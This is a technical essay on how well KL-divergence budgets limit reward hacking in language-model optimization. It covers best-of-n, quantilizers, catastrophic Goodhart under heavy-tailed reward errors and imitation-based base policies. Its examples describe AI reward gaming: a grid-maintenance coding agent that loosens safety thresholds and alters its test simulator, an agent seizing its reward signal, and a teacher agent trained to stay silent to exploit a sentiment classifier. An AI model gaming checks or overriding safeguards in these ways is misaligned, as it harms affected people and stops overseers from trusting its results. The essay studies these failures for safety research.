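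The two trained policies have the same proxy score and the same KL divergence, but one gains nothing in true value and the other gains twice as much as best-of-n. The extra nats show that training did something other than filter responses, but not whether the result is better or worse. We therefore can't tell from either side's comparison which method is more dangerous, because that depends on how training changes true quality among responses with the same proxy score.

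The commenters had only toy models as evidence. Sam Marks described a model that divides its effort among being both persuasive and truthful, being only truthful, and being only persuasive. Filtering its outputs for persuasiveness also makes them more truthful, but reinforcement learning may put all the effort into being only persuasive. Marks doubted that this explains the overoptimization seen in practice, because best-of-n also overoptimizes and the toy model doesn't reproduce that. Rohin Shah expected extreme outputs to be a worse problem for filtering than for training, because filtering can reach high scores only by sampling ever more unusual responses, while training can change how the model produces responses.

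LawrenceC gave an example that favors filtering at equal KL. The base policy is equally likely to produce any of a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one adversarial sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Keeping only rewards above 99 takes 4.6 nats and produces the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 times. A tilted policy with the same 4.6 nats produces it about 38% of the time. The two methods carry very different risks here at the same divergence, even though neither does any reshuffling.

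### Prompts

A developer can also optimize a system by rewriting its instructions, without training it or selecting among responses. Suppose a chatbot answers English questions in French once in a million replies. If it always obeys the added line "Answer in French", its KL divergence from the base policy is at least log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Best-of-n would need about 2.7 million samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

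The length of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Wahi stresses that a limit on added text is not a KL budget, because one line can change behavior substantially while a long addition may do almost nothing. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) measures the difference between two prompts by the KL divergence between the outputs they produce. By this measure, some gibberish strings were closer to an original prompt than GPT-4's readable attempts to reconstruct it. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses a related method to map how a model's output distribution changes when researchers repeat a prompt or append "Let's think step by step."

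Prompting can exploit a flawed proxy just as training can. Wahi describes a case in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. If the judge and inputs stayed the same, that change in approval rate requires a KL divergence of at least 0.72 nats. The true figure could be much higher, since the approval rate reflects only one aspect of the output.

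Wahi also works through an example with five possible responses, in which a restricted family of policies stands in for prompts. The base policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare responses, the family's highest-scoring policy has a true reward of 0.60, at about 1.2 nats. When the proxy instead overrates the most common response, the highest-scoring policy has a true reward of only 0.04, at about 0.4 nats. Real prompts may not behave like this family, but the example shows that a limited method isn't safe if the proxy's errors lie close to the base policy.

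KL divergence has the advantage of depending only on the resulting policy, not on how the developer produced it. *Prompt Baking* (2024) trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one, by minimizing the KL divergence from the prompted model. If the match is exact, the retrained model and the prompted model have the same KL divergence from the original, even though only the retrained model required training.

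Developers who combine methods have to measure the combined policy's KL divergence from the original policy. If they change the prompt and then choose the best of n responses, the best-of-n formula covers only the divergence from the newly prompted model. Adding the prompt's own divergence doesn't give a reliable upper bound on the total, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, if scores are normally distributed, a prompt that raises the average by two standard deviations moves the policy 2 nats from the original. Tilting the prompted distribution to raise the average by two more standard deviations produces a policy that is 2 nats from the prompted model but 8 nats from the original.

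## How much harm can fit inside a small KL budget?

A KL budget limits an average, but a developer may care most about one rare act, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. Suppose the base policy commits the act with probability p and the optimized policy commits it with probability a. To see how far K nats can raise a, sort the responses into those that contain the act and those that don't. The KL divergence is the divergence between the two sets of group probabilities, plus the average divergence within the groups. The second part is never negative, so

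$$K \ge a\log\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

The two sides are equal if the policy only makes the act more common and keeps the relative probabilities of everything else the same. Solving for a then gives the highest probability of the act that the budget allows.

| Budget | Base probability of the act | Highest under any policy | Highest under a quantilizer | Highest under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
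| 1 nat | 1 in a million | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million | 6 in a million |
| 10 nats | 1 in a million | 76% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| 1 nat | 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion | 6 in a billion |
| 10 nats | 1 in a billion | 52% | 0.0022% | 0.006% |

Best-of-n uses about 1 nat at n = 6 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

One nat of KL divergence is enough for a policy to do something in almost one in ten responses that the base policy does in one in a million. Filtering that keeps 37 responses in 100 uses the same amount. With 13.8 nats, which is log(1/p) for p = one in a million, the policy can do it every time. Stiennon and colleagues' two final summarization models were at 14 and 18 nats, so those figures alone couldn't rule out a model that always did something its baseline did once in a million summaries.

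The limit also falls surprisingly little when the act is extremely rare to begin with. The inequality implies that a is at most (K + log 2)/log(1/p), so the limit depends on p only through its logarithm. Making the act a thousand times rarer lowers the 1-nat limit from 9.5% to 5.9%, but lowers the quantilizer's limit a thousandfold.

These are upper bounds, and most policies will be far below them. A policy reaches the bound if the proxy gives the act a high score and everything else the same lower score, because all of the tilted policy's KL divergence then comes from making the act more likely. LawrenceC's adversarial sentence, which appeared 38% of the time at 4.6 nats, was essentially at the bound.

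The change can also be abrupt. Suppose the base policy commits an act one time in a million, and the proxy overrates that act by one point and scores everything else equally. The tilted policy then commits the act 0.015% of the time at β = 0.2, 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 95% of the time at β = 0.06. A developer who tested only at β = 0.2 would probably see nothing wrong.

An average over prompts can also hide the problem. A policy with a mean divergence of 1 nat could diverge by 13.8 nats on 7% of its prompts and not at all on the rest, which would let it commit the act every time on that 7%.

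### Limiting the average ratio or every ratio

KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so it can stay small even when a few of the ratios are enormous. In the 1-nat case, the act becomes 95,000 times more likely. The log of that ratio is 11.5, but its weight in the average is the act's new probability, only 9.5%, so it adds 1.09 nats. All other responses become slightly less likely, which lowers the total to 1.

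A quantilizer limits how much more likely each response can become than under the base policy. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, the limit is a factor of e, or about 2.7, and at 10 nats it is about 22,000. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, because it can select a response only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the probability of that is at most n times the response's base probability. Neither limit depends on how badly the proxy misjudges the response.

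*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) makes the gap between the two kinds of limit precise. It compares a generative model with a safe model that has had no access to a given copyrighted work. A KL limit of K controls the probability of an event only if the log-ratio is concentrated, meaning that it stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of its average except with probability δ. In nats, the result is

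$$a \le e^{(1+\varepsilon)K}\,p + \delta$$

For the 1-nat policy above, ε = 1.1 covers every response except the bad act, and δ is 9.5%. The first term is about 8 in a million, so δ accounts for nearly all of the danger, and the KL divergence does not control δ. A policy whose log-ratios were all close to 1 nat would have a limit much like the quantilizer's.

The same reasoning explains why quantilizers use a fixed cutoff instead of a smoother rule. Suppose we know that the base policy's average harm is at most C, but not which actions cause it. All the harm might come from the single action whose probability rose by the largest factor, m. The optimized policy's average harm could then be as high as mC, so to guarantee a limit on harm, we have to limit m. Among all policies that keep m at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward, because it raises the probabilities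 of the best-scoring actions by the maximum factor and reduces the rest to zero.

The online discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* treats this optimality result as the important part of the work, since ordinary training already has a KL penalty to keep a policy near its base. The guarantee requires accepting less proxy reward than the tilted policy gets at the same divergence.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

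The two-outcome bound limits how often an outcome occurs, but not how much proxy reward it earns. If rare responses can have enormous scores, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward by producing them only slightly more often. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked out the consequences in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

They write the proxy reward U as the true reward V plus an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential, or in symbols, if for every t > 0

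$$e^{tx}\Pr(X > x) \to \infty \quad\text{as } x\to\infty$$

Their main theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, then for any target M, however high, and any budget ε, however small, there is a policy with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] > M \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) < \varepsilon$$

For a light-tailed quantity, by contrast, a finite KL budget allows only a finite average, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the budget does. The difference comes from the entropy inequality behind the square-root ceiling, which bounds the average reward using the base policy's average of exp(r/β). When rewards are light-tailed, that average is finite for large enough β. When they are heavy-tailed, it is infinite for every β, so there is no ceiling.

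An example shows how little the extra reward can cost. Suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1. Its mean is 2. Rewards above 1,000 occur once in a million responses and average 2,000. Raising their frequency to 1% lifts the mean to about 22, and the two-outcome formula gives the cost as

$$0.01\log(10{,}000) + 0.99\log(0.99) \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

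A quantilizer with the same divergence could raise the mean to only about 2.1, because it could make no response more than 1.09 times as likely as it is under the base policy.

With a higher threshold, the policy can get the same mean for even less.

| Threshold | Base probability | New probability | Nats | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.082 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.011 | 22 |
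| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 22 |

Multiplying the threshold t by ten makes the reward for each success ten times as large, so the policy needs only a tenth as many successes for the same mean reward. The log-ratio for each success rises by only 2.3, so the total KL divergence falls. If the policy's probability of success shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t, the mean reward grows without limit while the KL divergence still goes to zero. No penalty coefficient β can prevent this, because the penalty goes to zero while the reward keeps growing.

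If the true reward is light-tailed, its average must return to the base policy's level as the KL divergence goes to zero, even when the proxy reward shows a huge improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the name is a little misleading, since the outcome is only as bad as not optimizing at all. Real damage requires something more, such as a true reward with a heavy tail on the bad side. The average true reward can then fall without limit at the same tiny KL divergence.

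The theorem carries over from distributions of numbers to language models because each token the model chooses is always added to the text so far, and the reward depends only on the finished response. A policy can therefore produce any distribution over responses, including one that changes each response's frequency based only on its score. An agent in an unpredictable environment has less control, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

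### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and one outlier could have been a sign of a heavy tail. The researchers gave more weight to the Llama texts, since nobody would use random tokens as a base policy.

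Such a sample doesn't reach very far into the tail. With 16,000 texts, the top score is roughly a one-in-16,000 event, which filtering would reach at 9.7 nats. The researchers therefore also used an adversarial search method that changes tokens step by step to raise the score. The best string it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. But the log probability of that string under Llama was −1,340, or about −10 per token. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of

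$$0.01\times(1339.70 + \log 0.01) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and would gain only 0.019 in average reward. (The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its own figures.) Filtering Llama's ordinary responses would gain far more at the same divergence.

The search found strings that were extremely improbable and not very rewarding, the opposite of what catastrophic Goodhart requires. This is good news for KL penalties, at least with these two models. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, and a fluent adversarial text would add much less KL divergence. If its log probability under the base policy were −50, using it 1% of the time would add less than half a nat.

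The test also measured the proxy reward, not the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed proxy strongly suggests light-tailed error, because a heavy tail in the error would have to be canceled out by a heavy tail in the true reward. That seems reasonable, but later tests have shown that light-tailed error isn't enough to make a reward model safe.

### What extreme scores reveal

*Whether or Where?* explains how different error tails affect best-of-n when the true reward has a maximum. Suppose answers are right or wrong equally often, with true rewards of 1 and 0, and each score is the true reward plus an independent error. To reach a very high score s, a wrong answer needs an error of s, while a right answer needs only s − 1. A high score is therefore evidence of a right answer only to the extent that an error of s − 1 is more likely than an error of s.

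| Type of error | How much more likely the smaller error is | Accuracy as n grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Increasingly, without limit | 100% |
| Laplace, with scale 1 | Always 2.7 times | 73% |
| Student-t | Hardly at all | 50% |

The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, so each extra point of error is equally hard to get. Student-t errors have power-law tails, so once an error is already a million, an extra point is very easy to get. The very top scores therefore give no information about whether the answer is right.

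A developer may not notice a heavy tail in time. In simulations with up to 512 samples, or about 5.2 nats, accuracy or its equivalent started to fall for every Student-t error with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (more degrees of freedom mean a lighter tail). With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising. In theory it must also return to its starting level in that case, but only at a number of samples, n, larger than the experiment tested. *Whether or Where?* proves that a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so a successful test at one budget doesn't show that a larger budget is safe.

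The same study examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses were less accurate than average. All six were on a programming benchmark, and one involved a 7-billion-parameter Starling model. With that model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random, at a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats. This happened even though the Starling family had looked light-tailed on Llama's chat responses.

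The spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where a lower n would help, with an AUC of 0.36 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Checking whether the top-scoring answers were correct gave an AUC of 0.98, and the ordinary accuracy of the reward model's rankings gave 0.97. These results are evidence against relying on tail measurements without labels, but failures were too rare to tell which of the other two predictors is better.

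A likely reason is that the errors depend on the true reward, as in the earlier example from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, where the scores of wrong answers varied more than the scores of correct ones. In simulations for *Whether or Where?*, best-of-n did worse than random selection when the errors were normally distributed and larger for worse responses. In one of these cases, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

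Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, nevertheless use the tail of the scores to decide how cautious to be. For each prompt, their method estimates the tail from the sampled responses, then picks a selection rule between the exponential weighting of the tilted policy and a gentler linear weighting, which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. It improved results on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences across a range of models. But they rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and by a "heavy tail" they mean that many responses score close to the maximum, whereas in catastrophic Goodhart the term means that scores are occasionally enormous. The method's success is compatible with the catastrophic Goodhart result but doesn't confirm it.

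### Replies to the theorem

The simplest remedy is to cap the proxy reward. If every response scores between −1 and 1, the reward is light-tailed and the usual ceilings apply again. But the cap has to be fairly tight. Capping the rewards in the 1/t² example at a million would leave the first three rows of the table nearly unchanged.

Capping each response's reward prevents a policy from getting a high average reward from a few extreme responses, but applying a bounded function to the average itself makes this problem worse. Once the average is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the best strategy is to keep it high with a few extreme responses while reducing the KL divergence toward zero.

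Capping rewards can introduce its own errors when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and capped rewards would give the system no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Another reply is that the theorem proves only that bad policies exist. Many other policies also score well, and training may never find the bad ones. Kwa and colleagues agree, and think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which might allow true reward to grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. Once it has used its whole budget, it can still make the exploits more extreme by making them rarer or by lowering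 the quality of its normal responses. When exploits supply most of the proxy reward, lowering that quality reduces the reward very little. This argument is plausible, but it is only a sketch, and nobody has shown that training behaves this way.

An earlier post about the work in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* said that it could be impossible to tell a bad policy from its base by watching its actions. One reader objected that a policy would normally have to encounter the extreme rewards in training to learn from them, and that such outliers would be easy to spot. The objection was accepted, and "impossible" was changed to "difficult". In the last row of the table, for example, an audit of 10,000 responses would have a 90% chance of missing every exploit, but a reward of a million would stand out in the training log. The remaining concern was that future systems might work out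 how to get an extreme reward without ever having done so in training.

The reassuring result for light-tailed error assumes that error and true reward are independent, which the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* calls "pretty unrealistic". The theorem about heavy-tailed proxy rewards needs no assumption about how the two are related. If both are heavy-tailed, almost any combination of error and true reward is possible at a tiny KL divergence, including a huge gain or a huge loss in true reward. The theory therefore predicts that the KL figure will be uninformative in this case, so one reader's conclusion that it predicts effectively nothing goes a bit too far.

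Kwa and colleagues prove that the problem also arises without a KL penalty, when we keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. Suppose, for example, that true reward is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that an independent error exceeds t with probability 1/t². At a high threshold, responses with either true reward are almost equally likely to be kept, so their average true reward is close to 0, the base policy's average.

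| Proxy threshold | Nats | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.02 |

Filtering still does much better at small budgets. At 0.6 nats it gets most of the possible gain, while a policy optimized only for proxy reward within the same budget could use all of it on rare, enormous errors. This is why *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests capping the largest probability ratio, as quantilizers do, as an alternative to bounding the reward.

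The post argues that heavy-tailed reward errors are more likely in practice when systems act in open-ended settings than when a reward model scores text. Agents in simulated worlds have exploited physics bugs to get values thousands of times higher than normal. A system rewarded according to its wealth might have a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation. Someone rating an answer on an unlimited scale might be manipulated into giving an absurdly high number.

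### Catastrophe with bounded rewards

Bounding the reward makes KL penalties effective again, but it doesn't make the proxy safe to maximize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a model in which the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. The designer must choose in advance a proxy for judging outcomes, and a highly capable agent then maximizes it with full knowledge of the environment. An agent that understands nothing is fairly safe in this model, because doing serious damage takes skill. But most outcomes a capable agent could bring about are much worse than the starting point.

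One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power outages and whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent acting at random would struggle to get even one change accepted.

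The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. Let v be the lowest acceptable average true reward, and let w be a level slightly above what the agent would achieve by maximizing an unrelated objective. Let p_att be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that an agent aiming for one particular outcome could bring it about. The information must be at least

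$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[v\log\frac{v}{w} + (1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-w}\right]$$

The part in brackets is the same two-outcome divergence that limits the probability of a bad event. The factor in front is there because any one good outcome may turn out to be out of reach, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p_att of them. If v is 0.5, w is 0.001 and p_att is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. A comparison between two responses conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons.

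That is a lot of data, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because they suppose that describing a single good outcome might take terabytes, and that a proxy might need millions or billions of these descriptions. They also assume that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. They relax the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that share a reward, and argue that a cluster may be no easier to reach than a single outcome. That argument is hard to accept for broad clusters. For example, "the lights stay on" covers countless outcomes, and an agent can usually bring about at least one of them.

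The last theorem from Marklund and colleagues, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent limited by a KL penalty. The agent chooses a probability distribution over policies and is penalized for that distribution's divergence from a mixture of policies that look best before anything is known about the environment. They call 1/β the optimization pressure and prove that even with very little information about the true reward, optimizing some proxy at some level of pressure does better than the starting mixture, provided that some policies in the mixture are better than others.

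The theorem doesn't determine the right pressure or guarantee that it will work with a given designer's proxy. The two-outcome bound also applies to this mixture, so if one in a million of its policies would cause a catastrophe in the actual environment, a divergence of 1 nat is enough to raise the chance of choosing one to 9.5%.

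## What happens when the base policy is itself imperfect?

KL divergence measures how far a policy is from the base policy, so a small divergence is only as reassuring as the base policy's own behavior. Developers may trust that the people whose writing the base policy imitates would never do certain harmful things, but they measure divergence from the base policy, which is an imperfect imitation and might do those things.

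### Close to the imitator, far from the person

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses two coins to show how a policy can be close to an imitator of a trusted person but far from the person. A coin that never lands heads represents the person, and one that occasionally does represents the imitator. Suppose the imitator's coin lands heads one time in 1,000, and an optimized policy copies the imitator exactly. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, and the optimized policy's is zero. But the optimized policy's KL divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does something the person never does.

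The gap can also be large when every probability is above zero. Suppose a person would do something harmful one time in a billion and the imitator does it one time in 1,000. A policy within 1 nat of the imitator can do it up to 22% of the time, which would put the policy 4.1 nats from the person. A 1-nat limit measured from the person would cap the rate at 5.9%.

Ordinary training doesn't close this gap. A network that learns to predict a person's text minimizes the person's divergence from the network, which is an average over what the person does. Acts the person never commits have no weight in that average, so giving one of them a probability of 0.1% barely increases the training loss. A KL budget instead averages over what the optimized policy does, and optimization may favor those acts if they earn high reward.

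### What a careful imitator can't rule out

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized imitator that predicts more carefully than any real network. It uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could be producing the data. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and programs that predict badly lose weight. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. After the imitator has learned from a trusted person's actions, an agent takes over and maximizes a reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a fixed budget.

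Now suppose an event E happens for the first time. For every program that predicts the person's behavior, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. The second program is longer by at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d$$

bits. Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward function, and u is a number that sets how close to the maximum reward the behavior must come. The constant d covers the code that searches for such behavior and joins the parts together.

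The longer program therefore starts with at least 2⁻ᐞ times the weight of the original, where the exponent is minus Δ. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights. When E does happen, at least that share of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict reward-maximizing behavior. If π* is the reward-maximizing policy and ξ is the imitator, every sequence of actions a satisfies

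$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a)$$

The log-ratio is then at most Δ log 2 for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL divergence. Each bit of description adds about 0.69 nats to this bound. (The paper divides by log 2 where its proof calls for multiplying, which makes the stated bound looser than necessary.) If Δ were 30 bits, a KL limit of 21 nats would let the agent pursue the reward almost without restriction, even if the person would never have acted that way. A cap on probability ratios wouldn't exclude this policy either, unless the cap were below 2^Δ, because the inequality limits every ratio and not only the average.

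The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Simple events run out extremely slowly. Reaching time step one trillion, for example, is a new event with a very short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training datasets. The agent can also copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, which leaves its whole KL budget unused.

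The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is bad, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. The agent also has to be capable enough to discover this.

The size of Δ matters too. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but even a 100-byte program has 800 bits, which corresponds to as much as 555 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a 10-nat limit on a single chatbot reply would fail. But the divergence in the theorem is the total over an agent's whole lifetime, and a long-running agent limited to 10 nats per reply could use 555 nats in 56 replies.

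The researchers object to measuring KL divergence from an imitator that never rules out any possibility. They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure, since total variation distance allows worse behavior even with a perfect base policy.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether real networks have a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive the reply was. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

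The researchers first tried a per-token KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. Either the agent found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned much. They then built a hard KL limit into the policy, which set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats per episode and four had 10, but they discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others.

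The agents learned to say nothing, because the student tended to answer silence with silence and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty exchanges use so few tokens that many fit into an episode, and their total reward can exceed that of a short, friendly conversation. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns to fit in more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this change, and the agent was only moderately successful at keeping the student silent.

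GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | First policy judged better | First policy judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The larger budget made the teaching worse and simpler, but even the smaller one made the teacher much worse than the unoptimized model.

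A budget of 10 nats corresponds to selecting one conversation in about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral. The inference is plausible, but nobody measured that divergence. The figure of one in 22,000 applies only if the agent behaves this way in nearly every episode. If it did so in half of them, the behavior would have to be rarer than about one in 2 billion in real conversations to imply a divergence of more than 10 nats.

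The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior is usually simple. Silence happened to be both simple and rewarding here. The experiment also had no better base policy for comparison, so it can't separate the damage due to Mixtral's imperfect imitation from the damage due to a poor reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter likened the result to adversarial images, in which a small change to a picture completely changes a classifier's answer.

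### Total and per-token budgets

Most of the KL divergence in the teacher experiment came from the first few empty replies. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text so far, so after several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts another.

Staying silent adds little KL divergence once earlier silent replies have made further silence likely under the base policy. Suppose, for illustration, that the base policy gives the first silent reply a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 5, the third 1 in 2, and each later one 95%. A policy that always stays silent adds 6.9 nats on the first reply, 1.6 on the second, 0.7 on the third, and 0.05 on each reply after that. Twenty silent replies add up to about 10 nats. If each had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 138 nats.

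Lengthening a conversation without raising the total KL budget can leave the agent's behavior just as abnormal, or make it more so, even though the average divergence per token falls. When Cohen and colleagues continued training with episodes of 512 tokens, which halved that average, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20 nats. The agent had already incurred the divergence needed to switch patterns, so the extra length mostly gave it more time in the new one.

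They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence. A per-token limit that allows 10 nats over 256 tokens would allow about 390 over 10,000, far more than an agent needs for one decisive change at the start.

A fixed budget for total KL divergence can run out when a useful change has to be made repeatedly. If better word choice uses 0.1 nats per sentence, a 10-nat budget is gone after 100 sentences, even if the document is much longer. Limiting the total is safer, but a hundred small improvements can use up the same budget as one large switch to bad behavior.

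### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring KL from a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, rather than averaging over all its models. The probabilities then usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

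For example, suppose two models of an engineer remain plausible.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the database | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Wait | 29% | 40% | 29% |
| Delete the database | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 11% |

An ordinary imitator that weighted the models equally would give deletion a probability of 0.5%, which an optimizer could amplify, whereas the pessimistic imitator rules deletion out.

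The guarantee follows directly. Write μ for the person's true policy and ν for the pessimistic imitator. As long as μ is among the plausible models, ν can't give any action a higher probability than μ does, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\mu(y)}{\nu(y)}\right] \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the person. If the person would never do something, no policy with a finite budget can do it.

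To keep μ in the set, the imitator compares each model's weight with the combined weight of all models at least as plausible, and drops the model if the ratio is below a threshold α. If α is less than δ times μ's initial weight, the probability of ever dropping μ is at most δ. A person takes many bits to describe, so μ's initial weight is tiny and α must be tiny too. The imitator then has to keep a vast number of models, which probably means asking for help very often at first. The requests become rarer, since the sum of their cubed probabilities is finite even over unlimited time.

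No practical version was available to test, because the method is computationally intractable and Cohen and colleagues don't know how to approximate it well. A group of separately trained networks might be a start, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe could occur, because all the networks could miss the same possibility.

Even if the base policy imitated a person perfectly, the KL constraint would only keep the agent close to that person. If the person had a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic act, a 1-nat budget would still allow a policy that commits it 9.5% of the time. The constraint would also restrict useful behavior that no person would think of. One commenter in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until we want an AI system to do something we couldn't do ourselves. Another argued that rewards generalize further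 than imitation, since we can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when the steps toward it look strange. Cohen and colleagues concede that their approach offers decent superhuman performance at best, which seems acceptable in settings where avoiding a single disaster matters more than maximizing performance.

### Exploits already in the base policy

A base policy may also exploit the proxy before any optimization begins. Tilting leaves the odds between equally scored responses unchanged, so if an honest answer h and an exploit e earn the same proxy reward, then for every β

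$$\frac{\pi^*(e)}{\pi^*(h)} = \frac{\pi_0(e)}{\pi_0(h)}$$

Suppose two coding models each pass a set of tests 10% of the time. In the first, 1% of the passing programs cheat, and in the second, half of them do. Tilting either model toward passing programs by the same amount produces the same KL divergence, up to 2.3 nats. At that limit, the first model cheats 1% of the time and the second 50%, a difference that comes entirely from the base policies.

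Actual training doesn't always preserve these odds. In the multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues, a small network became more accurate when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer on each prompt than when it accepted the same one on every prompt. They attribute this to parameters shared across prompts. Training on a prompt where the verifier accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on other prompts too, and training on a prompt where the verifier rejects it makes it less likely.

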